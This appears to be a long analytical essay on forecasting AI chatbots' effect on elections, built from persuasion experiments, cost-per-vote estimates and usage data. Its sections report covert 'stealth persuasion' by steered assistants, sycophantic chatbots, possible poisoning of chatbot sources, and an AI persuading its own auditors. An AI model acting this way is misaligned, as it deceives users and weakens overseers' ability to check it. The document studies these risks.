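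Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The researchers made the instruction deliberately cautious and used a second model to remove closing paragraphs in which the mention of basic income seemed forced. They changed only the instructions and did not train the models to persuade or have the assistant draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand and knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

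Based on this decomposition, reaching every user would at most double the effect, to about 0.07 SD. Persuasion training that made each argument 50% stronger, about the largest gain in the *Science* experiments, would then raise it to about 0.1 SD. For a much larger effect, the assistant would have to argue at greater length or keep returning to the subject, which users would be more likely to notice.

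### What it costs to recruit people to talk

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost, using their experiment on college fees. Their calculation is:

cost per net vote = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person

For advertisements, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube ad, or 5 cents per view. In the survey, the teacher's video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later. They assumed only 1% of this would carry over to real life, leaving 0.05 points, or 0.0005 net votes per view, so each net vote costs $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

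The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. An unpaid invitation on Meta cost $3.68 per conversation. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $2.64, because more of them accepted. Recruiting from Prolific, a website for paid studies, cost $2.39. They assumed each conversation would have the full 5-point effect from the survey, which gives $74, $53 and $48 per net vote. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so cheaper AI would hardly change these figures.

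Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements only because the calculation counts 1% of the advertisement's effect and all of the chatbot's. That 1% was the lowest answer in the survey of experts. The table shows the comparison using the median answer of 14%, using the highest answer of 60%, and treating both methods equally.

| Share of survey effect kept by ads | Share kept by chatbots | Cost per net vote, ads | Cost per net vote, chatbots |
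|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 60% | 60% | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

If both methods lose the same share of their survey effect, a vote won by chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as one won by advertising, whatever that share is. Even if the chatbot loses nothing, it is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their survey effect. By Google's own figures, these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would lower their cost per vote to between $5 and $16 even with the 1% assumption.

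Discounting a chatbot's effect as heavily as an advertisement's is probably too harsh. The experts were estimating how much of an advertisement's effect is lost when viewers can look away, and someone who types replies is paying at least some attention. But the chatbot's effect must still be somewhat smaller in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated it, because the transcripts suggested that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta. They also counted anyone who made a single statement to the chatbot as having had a full conversation.

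We can check the advertising figures against real elections. A cost of $7 per vote would mean about 140 net votes per $1,000, far more than the upper limit of 30 (or 77 by the narrower definition) from the Facebook experiment. For a presidential race, the $100 figure is much more realistic. But chatbots are also less persuasive in a presidential race than on college fees. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 0.3 to 0.6 points, as estimated earlier for the American election, the recruitment costs above imply $400 to $1,200 per vote, even if the effect is as large in ordinary use as in the survey, compared with about $170 for television advertising.

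Newer models would improve these figures, but not enough to make chatbots cheaper per vote than advertisements. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than a video on college fees. A gain of that size would cut a chatbot's cost per vote by a third, but with equal treatment it would still be more than 30 times that of an advertisement.

Another obstacle is the limited number of people who can be reached. Chen and colleagues calculate that trying to persuade all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta invitation to 130 million adults would bring in about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. If only 14% of the survey effect carried over, those 57,000 votes would fall to about 8,000.

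### Reach usually varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin, who led the study of microtargeting described earlier, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research on persuasion pays too little attention to reach. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more impact than a very persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

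The advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed fit this pattern, because the best of ten would be less than twice as effective as the average one.

In the two chatbot studies, an open conversation moved people about five times as much as a steered assistant's stealth argument moved those who encountered it. But the paid invitation on Meta drew only 0.88% of people into a conversation, while the steered assistant got its argument to about half of its users. Multiplying reach by effect gives an average effect across the whole audience of 0.0088 × 0.36 = 0.003 SD for the invitation and 0.034 SD, about ten times as much, for the steered assistant. A company that owns a popular assistant therefore has an advantage that a campaign could not easily match by building a more persuasive chatbot.

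The argument applies less well when the audience is already fixed, because it compares pieces of content whose audiences differ enormously. An assistant with a stable number of users can gain influence only by raising politics more often or arguing more effectively. Ratios of persuasiveness also stop being useful when the typical message does nothing. If most advertisements in a presidential race have almost no effect, a message that moves people by even 1 point could be dozens of times as persuasive as the average. Reach also adds little to the net effect if opposing messages reach the same people just as often.

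Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that the net impact of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces. Suppose a chatbot's slanted answer about a local judge moves a voter 5 points towards her. If the voter would otherwise have read a newspaper endorsement that moved them 4 points in the same direction, the chatbot has added only 1 point, but if they would have read nothing, it has added all 5. Survey experiments usually compare the chatbot with an unrelated conversation, which corresponds to reading nothing.

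### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

Most of the public data on political conversations comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations in the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting during one week of late September 2026. Only 0.01%, or one in 10,000, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues at all made up 5.75%.

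The share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, counted conversations whose main subject was politics and public records. These made up about half a percent of all conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of them ended in advice or a recommendation. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work.

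These shares rise as an election approaches. State primaries in May increased the share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September. In the weeks before the 2024 vote, election-related activity reached just over 1% of use, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, but that figure covered all of the company's products and countries.

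Persuasion fades, so a forecast depends on how long before voting people read an argument. An argument that a voter reads in September will have lost much of its effect by a November election, while one read on the way to the polling station will have lost almost none.

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. Participants on the platform built by Velez and colleagues had about 64 conversations each over eight weeks, so the 0.7% that were about the midterms come to roughly one for every two people. Probably well below half of participants had one, since some would have had several, and the payments encouraged heavy use. Still, 0.7% would be a large underestimate of the share of *users* reached.

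Claude's users may not be typical of chatbot users either. Epoch AI found that only 3% to 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in March and April 2026. About half of American adults use some chatbot, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). People who mainly use ChatGPT or Gemini might bring up politics more often or less often than Claude's users do.

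Some of these conversations are long. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR he spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, comparing candidates' positions with his own. A slanted assistant would have far more opportunity to influence someone like him than in the 54 words of a typical stealth conversation. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. Anthropic likewise found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where campaign experiments suggest voters are easiest to persuade.

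Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. This is a good reason to expect small effects on votes for president or senator. It applies less to a judicial race, where even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates and are asking because they haven't decided.

### Applying the discount

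A forecaster can now adjust the survey result for each of the three ways a conversation might start.

If a company has its assistant try to persuade users covertly for a couple of months on an issue that comes up now and then, a reasonable estimate of the effect is 10% of that of an open conversation, with a range from 0 to 20%. This estimate already accounts for users who never encounter the argument, so the only further adjustment for reach is to multiply by the share of the population that uses the assistant. If an open conversation moves people by 15 points and a fifth of adults use the assistant, the population shifts by 15 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. In an American presidential race, where an open conversation moves stated votes by 1.1 to 1.5 points, the same calculation gives a shift of 0.02 to 0.03 points.

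When a campaign recruits people, the forecaster can repeat the earlier Meta calculation with a smaller survey effect, because people who respond to an advertisement seem to engage less than paid participants. Nobody has measured how much smaller it should be. Keeping half of the survey effect is a reasonable guess, but the forecast should also show the results of keeping 14% and 100%.

The closest evidence on voters who consult an assistant on their own initiative is the pilot on social media, in which the assistant slanted its answers on a subject that participants had set out to discuss. Its effect of 0.17 SD was about half that of the open conversation about basic income. A reasonable first estimate is therefore that a slanted answer to a political question has half the effect of an open conversation, although the pilot covered a different subject and the researchers had paid people to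 raise it. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, an open conversation moved people without strong views by about 11 points, so a slanted answer might move them by 5 or 6. If 5% of voters asked such an assistant about the measure shortly before voting, the result would shift by about 0.3 points. An assistant that favoured neither side would not cause this shift, however many people consulted it.

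## Whether more capable models could exceed the old limits

Most of the population shifts calculated so far are well under 1 percentage point, although some of them assume models that out-argue champion debaters. People who remember how the alarm over Cambridge Analytica turned out often expect later models to do no better. Their argument has four premises:

1. Earlier campaigns and platforms changed few minds.
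2. They failed because people are hard to persuade, and better messages would have failed too.
3. AI persuasion resembles those earlier attempts in the ways that matter.
4. More capable models will not change whatever made people hard to persuade.

### Testing the argument

The evidence that persuasion has small effects is solid for American general elections, where campaign contact persuaded almost nobody. It is weaker elsewhere, because contact moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points and Fox News shifted votes in the towns that got it.

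When a message had little effect, researchers used to find it hard to tell whether the audience was resistant or the message was poor. AI lets them change the persuader and keep the audience the same. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this on British policy issues, models moved people by about 13 points and professional canvassers by about 7, so the human messages had been part of the limit. In the American presidential race, however, a conversation with a model moved stated votes by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, which is not clearly more than a single advertisement does. The limit there seems to lie with the voters, who had made up their minds about Trump long before. The second premise, that the audience sets the limit, therefore looks right for a presidential race but wrong for an issue that voters have barely considered.

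The last two premises depend on how people come to be talking with an AI in the first place.

### Which past cases AI resembles

AI persuasion is closer in form to door-to-door conversation than to advertising. A forecaster who starts from advertising will expect an effect near zero, but the record of door-to-door conversation is mixed. The political scientists Broockman and Kalla found that ordinary canvassing had almost no persuasive effect in general elections, but they have also tested a kind that works, called "deep canvassing". The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a personal story in return.

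*Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reports an experiment with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, even after voters had seen the opposing arguments. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the same researchers ran three more experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the one on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 SD for at least four months.

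That is 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25. In the British experiments, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen to 1.9 points after five to ten months. The comparison is rough, because the subjects and the delays differed and the canvassers' audience had not signed up to be persuaded. Still, it suggests that the lasting effect of a very good AI conversation is about as large as that of a very good human one.

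The two lines of research differ on why conversation works. AI seems to persuade mostly through facts, while arguments alone had no effect when canvassers used them. In 71% of the human conversations studied by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But they were typed exchanges about policy, and stories may matter more when the subject is a group of people. A chatbot that is honest about being an AI also can't tell stories from its own life.

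AI could also be compared to doctors and well-informed friends. People ask them for their views and usually assume they have nothing to gain, so they meet much less resistance than campaigners do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, leaves open whether AI will gain similar influence. People who treat models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might come to defer to them. Or models might add almost nothing, because advertisers and campaigners have already spent their careers refining persuasion.

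AI could also come to resemble a dominant news source, which influences people over years by deciding what they hear about.

The best comparison for AI persuasion depends on who starts the conversation and why. A campaign's chatbot that texts strangers resembles a canvasser, while an assistant that someone consults about a ballot resembles an adviser. For a whole election in the next year or two, forecasters should give most of the weight to the comparison with campaign contact, because few voters yet consult a chatbot about their vote.

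### Voters who ask for advice

A more capable assistant could raise two terms of the population formula. Better answers attract more questions, which raises the share of people reached, and earn trust, which may raise the effect per person.

Only a small share of U.S. adults use chatbots for election information so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults in a mid-October Pew Research Center survey said they were using chatbots for this. They made up 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey. Of the 8%, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% were checking claims they had come across elsewhere. Only 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote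 for.

That 15% of users is about 30 times the share of late-September conversations that Anthropic reported were about elections. The two figures come from different groups of users, but we would expect a large gap if many people ask about an election once or twice among hundreds of other chats.

Chatbots differ in how much voting advice they give. ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with it, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, NPR reported. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

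Suppose every chatbot slanted its answers the same way on a little-known ballot measure, and a slanted answer moved a voter by 5.5 points, as estimated earlier. If all of the 8% who ask chatbots about elections asked about that measure just before voting, the result would shift by 0.4 points. The true figure would be lower, because many of them ask about other races and they use chatbots from competing companies. A shift of 1 point would require 18% of voters to ask about the measure, a little over twice the share who now ask about elections at all. Chatbot use has grown quickly enough for that to be possible within a few years, so slanted answers could exceed the old limits on low-profile questions.

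### Campaigns that text voters

Campaigns have started using AI to text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes models that are loaded with campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. The models record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

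The clearest figures come from a 2026 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, used Convos to campaign for Chris Taylor by texting voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 responded. Deseret News (2026) reported that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

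The response rate was about 0.9%, almost the same as for the paid invitation on Meta. Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. It also said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That works out to 0.5% to 2% of recipients, so the firm may be counting only these longer exchanges as conversations. None of these figures measures persuasion, and the vendors have an interest in making them look good.

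If the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations raised support for Taylor on election day by 10 points among the people who took part, the gain would be 1,000 votes, or 0.09 points among everyone texted. Ten points is a generous assumption for an exchange of texts, though voters often know little about judicial candidates. Doubling either the model's persuasive effect or the number of people who replied to the first message would raise the gain to 2,000 votes.

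More capable models increase the effect per person on this route, but the reply rate limits the share of people reached, because more persuasive replies don't help with people who delete the first message. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and had no idea who was on the other end. AI also removes the limit on how many voters a campaign can talk to at once, but Wisconsin's 10,000 conversations averaged about 500 a day, which a few dozen volunteers could have managed.

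### Assistants as a main source of news

Half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures in the NPR report on voters. That is roughly a fifth of all adults. If assistants replaced newspapers and feeds for many of them, three terms of the formula could all rise. The assistant would reach people who never ask about politics, their information would become more one-sided if its answers leaned one way, and daily use would renew the effect before it faded.

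The experiment with a steered assistant gives a hint of how more capable models might exceed the old limits. Users came across the hidden argument faster after Velez and colleagues changed what the daily digest and home page showed. The effect on opinion was still tiny, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and a news source can influence people over years.

A company that tried this on a large scale would risk getting caught. Velez and colleagues point out that pushing users left or right in general, rather than on one issue, would change answers on many topics, and auditors could detect the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. They also mention the danger of outsiders planting biased material for chatbots to draw on, which requires no decision by the company. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the possibility that companies will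 sell control over the biases of ad-funded assistants to the highest bidder.

This route could come to reach a larger share of the public than any other. It is also the least like advertising, so the small effects of political advertising are a poor guide to it. The estimates of Fox News's effect, less than 1 point of the total vote, are a better starting point. The effect could be larger for an assistant that more people use than watch Fox News, or smaller if people check its answers against other sources.

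### Long relationships with companions

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, Barnes accepts that short attempts to persuade people have little effect, but argues that the main limit is time. No campaign can afford to have a person spend months with each voter, but an AI companion could. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than canvassers do, though Barnes admits that good data are hard to find.

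Barnes described two forms this could take. After some months, an AI companion might influence someone's opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. An assistant might be right about so many everyday matters that people trust it on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She called these "very made-up numbers".

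Trust would increase the effect on each person, and regular contact would increase how much of it lasts. Barnes notes that a persuader doesn't have to change someone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user by 13 points, a third of the effect lasts until the next conversation, and every repetition works as well as the first. The total effect would level off at about 19 points after each conversation and 6 points just before the next. The last assumption is doubtful because someone who has heard the best arguments five times has little reason to move again.

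Velez and colleagues have the closest data, but the evidence is weak. Over four weeks of ordinary use, average trust in their assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Stealth persuasion later had an effect of 0.060 SD on people who had trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD on the rest. Barnes's argument predicts this pattern, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and using an assistant for a month to plan trips and check facts is very different from having a friendship with it.

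Political loyalties also rarely change, despite all the time people spend with one another. By Barnes's figures, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. AI companions seem more likely to change opinions on subjects where people haven't already taken a side.

### Persuading a few people with power

The population formula measures average opinion, so it doesn't capture the effect of persuasion on decisions made by a few people. Suppose a city council is split four to four and the ninth member uses an AI assistant to prepare for votes. If slanted briefings raise her chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the measure's chance of passing also rises by 10 points. The same 10-point shift among 1% of voters in a referendum would change the overall vote by only 0.1 points.

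This route can reach nearly 100% of the people who matter, so a more capable model would have to increase the effect on each person. The experiments described so far recruited members of the public, and their results may not carry over to officials, who know more and hear from lobbyists, staff and opponents. One result suggests that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion only a little. In the British experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

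Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the special case of an AI system with its own goals persuading the people responsible for auditing it. Auditors have to deal with the system as part of their job, so the limits on reach that protect the public would not protect them. The old null results offer little reassurance about this case, because they measured the effects of messages on thousands or millions of strangers, not on the decisions of a few people.

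### Chatbots that agree with their users

In the routes described so far, the AI pushes people toward a view, but chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. Barnes predicted this, reasoning that companies that train models on simple customer feedback will get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs. Johnson told NPR that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned in the same NPR report that a chatbot may pick out material that supports the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

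As with a filter bubble, a chatbot that agrees with everyone hardly moves average opinion, but it could push the two sides further apart. Conversations with an AI raised petition signing mostly among people who already supported the petition, so an agreeable chatbot might also get both sides to act more without changing anybody's mind.

A company that trains its assistant to please users will also find it awkward to steer them, since the assistant would have to contradict them. Participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues rated a chatbot that openly argued against their views as 1.28 SD more biased than one that talked about autumn. This conflict is weakest when users have no view yet, as with an unfamiliar ballot measure.

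### How many voters a persuader would have to reach

The formula can be turned round to ask how many voters need to have a conversation for the result to shift by 1 point:

share reached = 1 / (effect per person × share that lasts × one-sidedness)

The table applies this to two contests. Its first two rows are assumptions, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Obscure ballot measure | Presidential race |
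|---|---|---|
| Effect of one conversation (assumed) | 21 points | 2 points |
| Share that lasts until the vote (assumed) | one third | one third |
| Lasting effect per person reached | 7 points | 0.67 points |
| Reach needed if only one side has an AI | 14% | 150% |
| Reach needed if messages split 75 to 25 | 29% | 300% |

The 21 points come from the open conversation about basic income. The lasting third is the figure Vargiu and Nai highlight from the American election study. The 2 points come from David Rand, who told Scientific American that chatbots moved people by "a couple of percentage points". He was describing a preference scale, so 2 points is a high estimate for votes. In the last row, the reach includes everyone who talks to either side's AI, and one-sidedness is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

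For the ballot measure, 14% is high but not absurd. It is about sixteen times the response rate in Wisconsin and less than twice the share of adults who asked chatbots about the 2026 elections. In the presidential race, one conversation with every voter would shift the result by only two thirds of a point, even if the other side did nothing.

If the people reached had the conversation on their way to vote, and the full effect lasted until they voted, the required reach would fall to 5% for the ballot measure and 50% for the presidency.

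The required reach also needs adjusting upward, because a real campaign talks to some people who already agree with it. In the basic income experiment, everyone who had an opinion heard arguments against that opinion, so nearly all of them had room to move towards the assigned side. If people who already agree make up half of those a campaign reaches and don't move, the reach required for the ballot measure doubles to 29%, or to 57% if messages are split 75 to 25.

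Greater persuasiveness alone would not be enough to shift a presidential result by 1 point. If conversations reached 10% of voters unopposed and a third of the effect lasted, a conversation would have to move votes by 30 points, fifteen times the assumed effect. The compute trend suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute would make models perhaps 15% more persuasive.

### Are the fears overblown?

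In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will swing elections in the near future. Drawing on work with his colleague Sacha Altay, he argues that political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and even a persuasive message has to compete for scarce attention. People also discount information from politicians and news media they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in both.

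The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a deeper reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that humans evolved to be careful about whom they trust and what they believe, so most propaganda and campaigning fails. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), he, Simon and Altay add that people who want misinformation can already find plenty of it, so producing more would not necessarily increase its audience.

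The experiments offer mixed evidence for Mercier's view. People in the British conversations were poor at judging what they heard. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A defender of Mercier could reply that people protect themselves by judging sources more than single claims, and that the participants had little reason to distrust their partner. Most of the effect was gone within ten months, which also favors his view.

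Sam Altman took the opposite view in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". On a narrow reading, his first prediction has come true for typed conversation, where models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. But if the best human persuaders hardly move a presidential vote, models could outdo them without producing the strange outcomes.

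Barnes sets a much stricter test for what she calls highly competent persuasion. Researchers would warn people that an AI might lie or try to manipulate them, then let them talk to it for as long as they wanted. The AI would pass if, half the time, people came away trusting it more than their other sources of information for at least the next few days. She gives a 15% chance that this becomes possible in time to matter.

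Barnes's best reply to the sceptics is that developers could put far more effort into training models to persuade. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, from which a model could learn what persuades. The reward model in the *Science* experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations, about one five-hundredth as many, and still raised the persuasiveness of small open models by a third. The models tested so far may therefore be much less persuasive than what a determined developer could build. Barnes also concedes that what people say right after a chat is a poor guide to what they will believe and do later. Training on those responses might increase the immediate effect without changing the share of it that lasts.

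The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Barnes uses the same evolutionary argument as Mercier, but applies it only to short interactions with people or systems we have no reason to trust. She also thinks the influence of social media is probably overblown. They mainly disagree about whether an AI can earn deep trust and then use it to change someone's politics without losing that trust. In the stealth experiment, users of the steered assistant found it more biased and became less willing to keep using it, as Simon would expect, but they trusted it no less than other users did, which fits Barnes's view.

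### What better arguments can move

Better arguments can increase the effect per person on questions people know little about and haven't taken a side on, and models have already been more persuasive than human campaigners on such questions. Better arguments are likely to add much less in a presidential race, where voters tend to know more and to have already taken a side.

People turn their attention to an AI assistant because it is useful, not because it argues well. They use it to fix code or plan holidays, and some later ask it about a ballot measure. Making AI more useful may therefore increase its political influence more than making it more persuasive. People probably also come to trust an assistant because it is right about things they can check. A company could lose that trust by using its assistant for propaganda, though it might accept the loss to influence one important vote.

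Competition depends on who controls the models. If both campaigns use equally good ones, their effects largely cancel, and further progress gives neither side an advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still tilt the contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A supplier that helped only one side would raise one-sidedness from 0 towards 1 without making its model more persuasive.

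The old limits should therefore hold for a presidential vote unless several terms of the formula increase greatly at the same time. They are most likely to be exceeded on an obscure question when one company's assistant has most of the users, leans one way and answers people in the last few days before they vote.

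## Choosing indicators and writing forecasts that can be checked

Researchers can check a forecast that a conversation with a leading model will move opinion by 20 points in a stated kind of experiment by a stated date. The forecast that AI will transform persuasion is too vague to score. Someone who puts probabilities on enough specific forecasts will learn how good their judgement is. The population formula is a good source of such forecasts because researchers can measure most of its terms separately.

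### How well people predict persuasion

Working in politics does not seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups with those of members of the public. The test covered 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that the professionals did no better than the public, and that neither group did much better than chance. Stafford notes that the professionals also disagreed with one another, so they did not share a mistaken rule of thumb.

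People can predict the effects of other kinds of message somewhat better, but they tend to overestimate them. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would change attitudes and behaviour on masks, compared with a baseline message. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

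A forecaster should start from effects measured in experiments and distrust any higher estimate based on how impressive a chatbot's arguments seem.

### Forecasts people have already made

Several forecasts about AI persuasion concern a rating that OpenAI used to publish. Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rated its models' persuasive ability as low, medium, high or critical. Its o1-preview model scored medium before safeguards, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

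An AI Digest survey asked 421 people how likely OpenAI's persuasion rating was to rise to high by the end of 2025. The median answer was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, specified "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion". By January 2025, eight forecasters had put the chance at 40%. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team posted the same question on Metaculus in February, and ten forecasters put the chance at 41%.

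In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the survey's organisers could not score the answers. Even a clear "yes" would have been weak evidence about elections, because the rating was a company's judgement of its own model and did not include how many people the model would reach.

In the rest of the survey, the median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly close, but respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against about 0.6%). If persuasion is similar, forecasts of how many people will talk politics with a chatbot need wider ranges than forecasts of a conversation's effect in an experiment.

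*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* makes a forecast about reach, predicting that politics would rise from about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude to about 0.7% around the November 2026 election. Anthropic later reported that more than 5% of conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. Comparing the two figures can't settle whether the forecast was right. The forecast was extrapolated from monthly data and was for conversations mainly about politics and public records, while Anthropic's figure covers a single day and uses a different definition.

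Careless wording can also misrepresent a forecast after people have made it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a given scenario. Its report then presented the answers as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the report after readers objected.

### Turning an analysis into a question

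These failures suggest a procedure:

1. Choose one term of the formula, such as the share reached.
2. Fix the population and the comparison, such as a neutral chat or a campaign advertisement.
3. Fix the scale, the time of measurement and the statistical test.
4. Name the source that will settle the question, a deadline, and a backup in case the source stops reporting.
5. Write down, before seeing any result, which results would change the forecast and by how much.

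The third step is easy to neglect. Velez and colleagues describe the effect of their stealth persuasion as statistically significant, based on a one-sided test they had registered in advance (p = 0.025). The usual two-sided 95% interval just touches zero, so forecasters would have disagreed over how to resolve a question on whether the effect would be "significant". After registering the study, Velez and colleagues also had to decide how to convert a five-point attitude scale into votes, and they counted people in the neutral middle as voting against a basic income. A different choice could have changed the estimated effect, which was 1 percentage point.

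### Eight indicators

The table lists measurements a forecaster could use to check whether the terms of the formula are changing. The thresholds are judgements, and most are just outside the ranges that current evidence supports.

| Indicator (term of the formula) | Latest value | Change the forecast at | Who could measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in ordinary use as a share of the survey effect (reach, effect per person) | About 10% for a steered assistant (0 to 20%) | 25% | Academics, AI companies | It rises if the survey effect falls |
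| Share of conversations about elections (reach) | 0.51% in late September 2026 | 2% in late September 2028 | AI companies | It is not the share of users |
| Effect of one policy conversation with a new model (effect per person) | About 13 points out of 100 | 20 points | UK AI Security Institute, academics | Participants or prompts may change |
| Share of the effect left later (lasting share) | 25–40% after a month, 5–25% after five to ten months | 50% after a month | Teams that re-survey participants | People who drop out may differ |
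| Effect when an opposing AI also argues (one-sidedness) | Unknown | 3 points away from simple addition | Academics | Few voters hear both sides equally |
| Cost per net vote (all terms) | $400–1,200 in a presidential race | $170, the estimate for television | Campaigns, academics | It depends on assumed discounts |
| Campaign spending on AI conversation (reach) | No public total | $190 million per US election cycle | Journalists, researchers | Campaigns buy things that do not work |
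| Slant of chatbots' answers (one-sidedness) | No standard measure | 0.2 in two audits running | Universities, public bodies | The facts may favour one side |

Models' persuasive effects can be compared reliably only when everything else stays the same. Before launching their platform, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about basic income on people from Prolific. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. Among the registered voters in the main study, an open conversation on the same subject moved opinion by 0.36 SD. The conversations may have differed in other ways, but much of this drop probably comes from who took part. Someone who mistook the 0.36 and 0.82 for results from two generations of model would wrongly infer a leap in persuasiveness. A useful series would therefore test an old model alongside the new ones each time, with the same issues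 and several prompts.

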